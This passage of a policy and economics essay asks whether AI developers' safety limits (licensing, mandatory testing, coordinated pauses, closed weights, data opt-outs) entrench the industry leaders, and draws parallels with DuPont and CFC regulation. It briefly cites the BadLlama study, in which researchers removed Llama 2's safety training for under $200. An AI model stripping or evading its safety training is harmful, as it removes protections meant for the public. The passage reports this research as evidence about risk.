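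The change made commercial sense. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. Producing them required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so DuPont expected fewer competitors and higher margins. Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But the market for substitutes would exist only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs everywhere. Some observers suggested that the expiry of DuPont's patents had influenced the decision, but company officials denied this. In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, low margins on CFCs and high expected margins on the substitutes were enough of a motive without the patents.

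DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted a complete phase-out within about ten. The company backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000. It did so partly because it feared a stricter American law, and it wanted assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. It acted on its pledge 13 years after making it, once it had a profitable alternative.

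DuPont's change of position was self-interested, but it still helped produce an effective treaty. Its announcement showed that a phase-out was feasible, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Use of the two main CFCs fell even faster than DuPont had expected. Small producers that could not make the substitutes, especially in developing countries, lost the most.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted from the limits on CFCs. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the restricted supply and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which undercut the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. A leader that asks for regulation may not be able to control how legislators and customers respond.

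### Licences and mandatory tests for AI

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. OpenAI was then in the lead with GPT-4. A few days later, the company said that smaller developers and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

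Critics accused the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge in October 2023 against Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta was publishing the weights of its own models at the time, so it had a commercial reason to oppose licensing. Compliance costs were unlikely to hurt a company of its size, and its objection was about which ways of releasing models the law would allow.

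Amodei's proposal of June 2026 raises the same issue in more detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for:

- mandatory testing by a qualified third party of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers
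- government power to block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks
- strong security for model weights
- prompt reporting of serious safety incidents.

The cost of testing would matter little to Anthropic, but delay could matter more. If a new model would add 10% to the $10 billion annual revenue of the leader in the example, blocking its release for a month would cost about $83 million in sales, four times the annual cost of testing. The company with the most dangerous model, usually the leader, would face this risk first.

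Open-weight developers could lose much more. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add filters, monitor users or withdraw the model after a failed test. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. A requirement to keep weights secure would also be hard to reconcile with publishing them. For models above the threshold, the proposal could delay a closed developer but prevent an open one from publishing its weights. This unequal effect may still reflect a real difference in danger, since users can cheaply train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests.

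Smaller companies also complain that legal uncertainty is itself expensive. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, told US antitrust agencies in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that when rules are complex or ambiguous, a small company's only rational choice may be to give up an activity that would have been good for competition. The submission was about antitrust rules, but the reasoning also applies to safety tests with vague standards.

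Supporters of AI regulation reply that size thresholds put the burden on the leaders. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law that Anthropic supported, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If the testing rule in the example had the same revenue threshold, the $50 million entrant would pay nothing. The leader would pay $20 million and gain no customers, so it would have no reason to support the rule as a way to remove small competitors.

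A threshold protects medium-sized challengers less. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay about 4% of it for the same tests, 20 times the leader's share, and it is much more likely than a tiny start-up to threaten the leader. Amodei's essay mentions a threshold for computing power but none for revenue, so his proposal could also reach a company that has raised a lot of money and sold very little. A $20 million testing bill would be a burden for such a company but probably not a fatal one, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations would itself cost about $140 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic speed for an Nvidia H100 chip, that run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which the estimate prices at $2 each.

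Amodei explains the timing of his proposal by writing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so binding rules might have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and called for binding tests after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what frontier models could do in cybersecurity. This later call for stricter law is evidence against the idea that Anthropic backed transparency merely to head off such law. It is weaker evidence against the entrenchment explanation, because Anthropic had also become a leader by then. Similarly, DuPont's scientists had good evidence of harm when the company's commercial interests changed.

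### Why an agreement to slow down raises antitrust questions

Leading companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. This would help rivals rather than raise their costs, because companies outside the agreement could keep going and catch up. But the members could benefit at their customers' expense by spending less on research while charging the same prices. Antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements between competitors.

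In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output because the companies promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

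A safety motive may not protect a company from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the limit addressed catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

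The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact with verification and penalties is the riskiest, because the features that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if firms can see one another's progress, which would require the sort of contact that antitrust lawyers advise against.

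### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would reduce the value of a subscription.

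So (2026) reports in *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* that the plaintiffs support each company's right to slow down independently for safety reasons. They also do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or requesting an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with collective restraint.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. The companies' public statements are easy to prove, but several executives endorsing an idea on the same day is weaker evidence of an agreement than a commitment to stop particular work. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, parallel behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to proceed. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling or settlement.

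### For and against an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one before starting work. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would go beyond conversations by letting companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce listed security risks. These include weapons development, loss of human control and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

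Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay but would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would be confidential, so customers and smaller competitors could not use them to check whether a delay was as narrow as the companies said.

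Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose writers advised the bill's sponsors on it, makes the fullest case for the bill. It argues that companies cannot wait months for an official opinion when a new danger appears. In late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The subscribers sued six weeks after the article appeared, which supports the point.

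The new bill also has a precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Many companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed an exemption the following year. That exemption covers sharing information and helping other companies. The new bill also covers agreements to hold back products, which are much closer to what cartels do.

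The article also shows that safety and commercial advantage can coincide. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Releasing new models only to trusted partners could delay distillation and help rebuild the lead, but only if every American company with comparable models did the same. An exemption for coordinated delays would therefore allow an agreement that keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading and also keeps the leaders ahead.

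Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, objects to companies asking for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and named no company. The combination does deserve suspicion, because the leaders' main problem with a slowdown pact is that outsiders catch up, and regulation could prevent that. The Trump administration has since dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own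 structure for safety talks.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

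Congress has not settled the matter. Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Felstead prefers a law that would require frontier developers to stop when their models pass specified capability thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so they would need no exemption. Congress would also set the thresholds, which would leave the leaders less room to design a pause around their own products.

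## Did AI developers stop sharing their work once they were ahead?

A company can stop sharing its research without a law or an agreement with its rivals. Publishing helps a newcomer recruit and build a reputation, but once a company has something worth copying, it benefits from secrecy. OpenAI is the best-documented example because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made the founders' private messages public.

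### The founding promise and the 2016 email

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In the launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2015), the founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a court filing. Open-sourcing technology means letting anyone use and modify it, and the words "when applicable" left OpenAI to decide when to do so.

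Google was the leader at the time. Altman testified in 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). In 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at his brain-implant company that he feared OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Lopatto and Robertson's running notes from the courtroom, *Law* (2026).

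On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. He linked to an essay by Scott Alexander, the blogger who later defended the plan to "burn the lead". Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, summarised the essay's argument for Musk. If AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computing power build the unsafe kind.

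Sutskever agreed in an email to Musk that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in the main text of its own account of the dispute with Musk, but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

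The email is good evidence that Sutskever expected openness to be temporary and saw a selfish use for it in the meantime. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned to stop sharing its work once it was ahead. Sutskever tied the change to how close anyone was to powerful AI, and his reason for it would have applied equally to a laboratory in second place. One founder's email and a one-word reply are also not a company policy.

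OpenAI eventually told the public, in its April 2018 charter, that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It was still behind Google then. Researchers who joined after that date could have known what to expect, but those who had joined in the first two years because of the promise of openness could not.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI set the first major limit in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but held back the full version with 1.5 billion because, it said, it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 was the best public text generator of its time and set records on seven of the eight language tests in the paper.

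OpenAI's lead was narrow, because GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a known design that Google had invented. In August 2019, two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size and estimated that anyone could repeat the work for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI meanwhile released increasingly large versions of GPT-2. It published the full model in November, nine months after announcing it, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

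In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing a promise to open-source its technology for the public benefit with a promise to "distribute" it. Two months later it began selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Customers could send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a reply, but they did not get the model itself. OpenAI said it chose this approach because the revenue would pay for research, few customers could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off anyone who misused it.

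In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open", as The Mendocino Voice reported from the trial. OpenAI led in language models by then, but Altman did not think it led overall. On October 1 he wrote that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars to "hold a candle to DeepMind", according to Internal Tech Emails. OpenAI's need for money therefore explains the licence better than its lead does. OpenAI also still published its methods, including GPT-3's design and training data, and in May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model of the same size.

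OpenAI kept its methods secret too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and amount of computing power, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. No rival had a public model as capable, and GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year.

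OpenAI therefore became less open in steps, and it withheld the most when its lead was longest. But its models also became more capable at every step, and Sutskever had given greater capability as the reason to share less in his 2016 email. OpenAI's history alone therefore can't show whether it closed because of its lead or because its models were more capable. Sutskever's own explanation in 2023 did emphasise competition, a reason he had not given in the email.

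### What Musk's lawsuit established

Musk claimed that he had given OpenAI $38 million on condition that it remain a non-profit and be open source. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear and sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury there was no record of a promise to open-source everything. Musk's lawyer argued that the founding charter required OpenAI to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

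In May 2026 the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of that dispute, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

The evidence from the case is more informative than its outcome. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's side said in closing arguments that the company had removed the open-source wording to avoid speeding up its competitors. The exact wording is uncertain because this is a reporter's paraphrase, and it dates the change to 2022, while OpenAI's filing dates it to April 2020. The motive is also unclear, since a company might want to slow its competitors to protect its sales or to keep a dangerous race from getting faster.

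Messages from 2022 are harder to read as caution. On October 1, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing an open model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a start-up known for its open image generator. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had already demonstrated GPT-4 to the board that summer, so the model he proposed to release was close to obsolete.

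*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes text messages from the same year. Sutskever complained that OpenAI's open-source effort was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, thought reaching more developers would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release one.

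OpenAI did not publish such a model at the time, but the proposal shows that a leader can hurt challengers by releasing a model openly, because a free model lowers the price a start-up can charge for a similar one. This resembles predatory pricing more than raising rivals' costs, except that the leader gives up little if it has already built a better model to sell.

### Google closed while it was catching up

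Google, by contrast, was the leader in 2017 when its researchers published the transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. The following year, Google gave away the weights of BERT, then one of the best models for analysing text.

Google became more secretive after it fell behind. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products, according to The Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had added layers of approval and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had just reached the top of a popular ranking, but the company had spent most of the previous two years behind OpenAI.

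Google could publish the transformer at little risk because nobody was using it to threaten Google's main business. Once a rival had built a popular product on Google's research, each new paper could help that rival. Google changed its publishing policy because a serious competitor had arrived, and it did so when it lost its lead.

### Meta and xAI

Meta was behind OpenAI when it released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. That July it made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that an open model would keep it from depending on a competitor's closed one.

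In 2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed many users, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety risks, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, and kept the weights private. Meta had not taken the lead by then, but it had spent billions of dollars on staff and computing power, which gave it more reason to seek a direct return on its models.

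Musk's company, xAI, published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, weeks after he first sued OpenAI. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, a model about a year old, when it was already selling Grok 4. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," he answered, according to Lopatto and Robertson. Musk also called xAI the smallest competitor, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers. A company that waits a year to publish a model can keep most of its commercial value and still describe itself as open.

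### Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, though their policies differ. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and of its flagship V4 in April 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that openness helps attract talented people. Sutskever made the same argument about recruiting in 2016.

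Alibaba has published dozens of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, only through its own service. Alibaba and DeepSeek both trailed the American leaders, so their global rank cannot explain why DeepSeek published its best model and Alibaba did not. Alibaba has a large cloud business that earns money when customers run models on its computers. DeepSeek also sells access, but it depends more on outsiders to spread its work. Open weights also help any Chinese developer reach foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers, since those customers can run the model on their own.

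### Do companies open up when they are behind?

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that a company gains from giving software away if this raises its profits on something else by more than it loses in sales. A company is most tempted to do this when it lags behind the leader, because it has few sales to lose. Meta's early Llama policy closely matches this description, with advertising as the other source of profit.

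The theory is less clear for a leader. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an established developer that chooses how open to be before a competitor enters the market. If greater use improves a developer's model only a little or a great deal, the leader prefers to be more open. If the effect is between these extremes, the leader restricts openness so that the competitor learns less.

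Few studies have tested this directly. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) traced releases over several years and found that large companies had tended to keep their most powerful systems closed since GPT-2, but it did not compare leading companies with those behind them. In December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14 on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. Neither company was the leader, so being behind does not in itself make a company transparent.

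The main cases give the hypothesis mixed support.

| Developer and period | What it did | Position at the time | Does it fit "open when behind, closed when ahead"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–18 | Published most of its research | Behind Google | Yes |
| Google, 2017–18 | Published the transformer and BERT | Ahead | No |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Held back GPT-2 for nine months | Ahead in text generation | Yes |
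| OpenAI, 2020 | Sold access to GPT-3 | Ahead in language models, but behind DeepMind in Altman's view | Partly |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Kept GPT-4's methods secret | Ahead | Yes |
| Google, 2023 | Delayed research papers | Behind in chatbots | No |
| Meta, 2023–24 | Published the Llama models | Behind | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023–26 | Never published Claude's weights | Behind, later ahead | No |
| xAI, 2024–26 | Published mainly older models | Behind | Partly |
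| OpenAI, August 2025 | Published open-weight models below its best | At or near the front | Partly |
| Alibaba, 2025 | Kept Qwen3-Max closed | Behind | No |
| DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Published its flagship models | Behind | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | Behind | No |

Five of the 13 cases fit the hypothesis, five do not and three fit in part. Three of the five that fit are OpenAI's. Without OpenAI, two cases fit and five do not. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the count cannot measure how strong the pattern is, but it does show how much the hypothesis depends on OpenAI.

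The evidence better supports the half of the hypothesis about leaders. Google's early openness is the only case in the table of a leader giving away its best work, and it happened before language models were a large business. Companies that are behind have both shared and withheld theirs. Whether a developer expects to make money selling access to its models predicts its openness at least as well as its rank does. OpenAI closed GPT-3 when it began selling access, and Google held back papers when chatbots began to threaten its products.

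Anthropic is the clearest exception. It has never published Claude's weights, either when it trailed OpenAI or when it led. In 2023 it said it generally kept capability research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic did not adopt this policy after gaining a lead, although the policy does suit a company that sells access to its models.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a different kind of exception. These two models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and that he expected its lead to be smaller than in earlier years. OpenAI therefore opened up as its lead shrank, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was still at or near the front. It kept its best model closed, and launched GPT-5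 two days later. Altman had proposed a similar plan in 2022, which was to give away a model that others could soon match.

### The safety case for closing

The strongest argument for keeping weights private is that a developer that publishes them and later discovers a dangerous ability can do nothing about the copies. Built-in refusals offer little protection. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

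The harm a mistake could do also grows with capability. A weak model that writes spam adds little to what spammers can already do. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon might cause a disaster through a single user, and a company that published it would have to be confident that no future user, and no later improvement by outsiders, would lead to one. On this view, a developer should share less as its models improve, even if it sincerely favored openness at the start.

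There are also safety arguments for releasing models openly. Outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they can only query, and defenders can use it too, not just attackers. OpenAI's founders originally argued that wide access would prevent any one person or company from controlling the technology. But these benefits shrink if a single attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent.

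The safety case for keeping a model closed depends on how much danger its release would add to what people can already download. Publishing the world's most capable model could add a great deal, while publishing one slightly worse than an existing open model adds almost nothing. A developer sincerely concerned about safety would therefore keep its best model closed if it were ahead, but could publish it if it were behind. The commercial explanation predicts the same pattern, so even a perfect match between rank and secrecy would not reveal developers' motives.

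OpenAI applied this standard to gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to the dangers of existing open models. OpenAI also postponed the release to run more safety tests.

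A company's behavior after others catch up is better evidence of its motives, because danger is then no longer a good reason to withhold the model. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after others had replicated it, which fits the safety explanation. But it did not publish the weights of the original GPT-3 models, even when it retired them in January 2024 and stronger models from Meta and the French company Mistral were already free to download. Danger can hardly have been the reason by then, although OpenAI may have seen no benefit in publishing an old model.

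The kind of information a company withholds also helps to show its motive. Details of how to make a model more capable could help both competitors and dangerous users, so a company might keep them secret for either reason. Findings about how a model fails mostly help people to protect themselves, so a company motivated by safety would publish them, or at least give them to governments and other developers if publication would help attackers. With GPT-4, OpenAI kept its methods secret but published a long account of the model's risks, including harmful answers that testers had obtained from early versions. This is how a company motivated by safety would act, even though Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for the secrecy.

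The evidence on Google is less favourable. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company suppressed papers on security flaws. If the employee's account is right, concern for its commercial reputation affected what Google published about safety, since the danger of misuse cannot explain hiding an unflattering comparison.

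## Did limits on data come after the data had been used?

Training a model on data is harder to reverse than keeping a model secret. A company can still publish a secret model, but what a model has learned stays in its parameters even if the developer later deletes the training text.

A company that limits its use of data after training models on it loses less money than it would under most other limits. It can stop collecting web pages and still earn money from the models it has already trained, whereas it would lose sales by withholding a finished model.

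A developer that collected text early also keeps its copies. When a website asks crawlers to stay away, the request usually stops only future visits, so the developer can train its next model on the old copies. Newcomers can often get the same copies of public web pages, though. The non-profit Common Crawl has published web archives that anyone can download since 2008. Early collectors gain most when nobody else can obtain the data, or when newcomers apply owners' current restrictions to old copies and early collectors do not.

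The main cases differ in how voluntary the limit was and in what the company kept.

| Limit | Voluntary? | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook deletes face templates, November 2021 | Yes, but after a lawsuit and a regulator's order | The recognition model and users' photos |
| OpenAI lets websites block its crawler, August 2023 | Yes, under growing legal pressure | Models already trained on the web |
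| OpenAI promises Media Manager, May 2024 | Yes | Everything, since the tool missed its deadline |
| Anthropic agrees to destroy pirated books, September 2025 | No, it settled a lawsuit | Its models and its scanned books |

### OpenAI's crawler opt-out and Media Manager

On August 7, 2023, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* reported that website owners could now block GPTBot, the program that collects pages for training OpenAI's models. Owners do this in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had never before published a way to keep pages out of its training data. Owners could already block Common Crawl, whose archive supplied much of the text for early language models, but few had a reason to do so before chatbots became popular.

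GPT-4 had been on sale for five months when OpenAI introduced the GPTBot opt-out, and its training data ran up to September 2021. ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* noted that website owners could not remove their pages from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It also reported speculation that the opt-out might help OpenAI lobby for rules against scraping, which would have raised rivals' costs after OpenAI had done its own early scraping.

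OpenAI introduced the opt-out when it was ahead and had already used the data, so its restraint was late in both senses. But Google offered a similar opt-out in September 2023, when it was behind OpenAI in chatbots. Both companies had trained on web data and faced complaints about it, which explains the timing better than their competitive positions do.

Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that a 2019 EU directive lets companies mine web content unless the rightholder has objected in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such objections, so honouring an opt-out in Europe no longer counts as voluntary restraint.

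Because a robots.txt file protects a website rather than a particular work, a photographer cannot use one to stop a crawler from copying a picture that someone else has posted. In May 2024 OpenAI promised to solve this problem with a tool called Media Manager. Creators would tell OpenAI what they owned and whether the company could train on it, and OpenAI hoped to have the tool "in place by 2025", according to its *Approach to data and AI*. In a June submission to the US Copyright Office, OpenAI (2024) said that it planned to launch Media Manager in early 2025 and that the tool would identify works by how they look or sound.

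Critics immediately objected that the offer ignored past scraping, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*. OpenAI then missed its deadline for the opt-out tool. A former employee told *TechCrunch*, "I don't think it was a priority" (quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, 2025). PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given its last update in August 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the tool since.

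Recognising copies of text, images, audio and video is technically hard, so the delay alone does not prove bad faith. But OpenAI still benefited from the promise before it had built anything, because it could point to the planned tool while the Copyright Office was studying how the law should treat AI training. A company deserves little credit for a limit on data until it has put that limit into effect.

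### How quickly websites closed

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured how website owners responded to the new crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), they examined 14,000 websites whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public datasets for training language models. They took the largest sources in each dataset and a random sample of 10,000 others, then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

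The researchers counted text as restricted if its website completely barred at least one of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of text in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news sites within that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

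The surge began right after OpenAI and Google introduced their opt-outs. Many owners therefore refused as soon as they had an easy way to, and some would probably have refused earlier. But ChatGPT had also made owners more aware of how developers used their pages, so the later refusals only partly show whether they would have refused in 2020.

OpenAI, the leader, lost the most access. Websites barred its crawlers from 25.9% of the text in C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to website owners not knowing about smaller developers or not updating their lists of blocked crawlers. This is evidence against the entrenchment explanation, because an opt-out that mainly kept out the company that introduced it would be a poor way to burden rivals.

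Closures have continued since then, although one study of popular sites found an initial surge followed by slower growth, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) recounts. The rate depends heavily on which websites researchers count:

- News: the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*. Among the sites that the news standards body IPTC tracks, 41.3% block Common Crawl and about 38% block GPTBot, as IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows.
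- Popular sites: in September 2025, 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked GPTBot, but only 10.6% of the top million did, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*.
- Ordinary sites: Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in October 2026 and found opt-outs from AI training on 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech ones, with Poland, Slovakia and Hungary in between.

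Lawenda found that web platforms and hosting companies, rather than website owners, had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones by default. When a provider opts its customers out automatically, 60–95% of their sites stay opted out, but at most 2.1% of customers opt out when they have to switch the setting on themselves.

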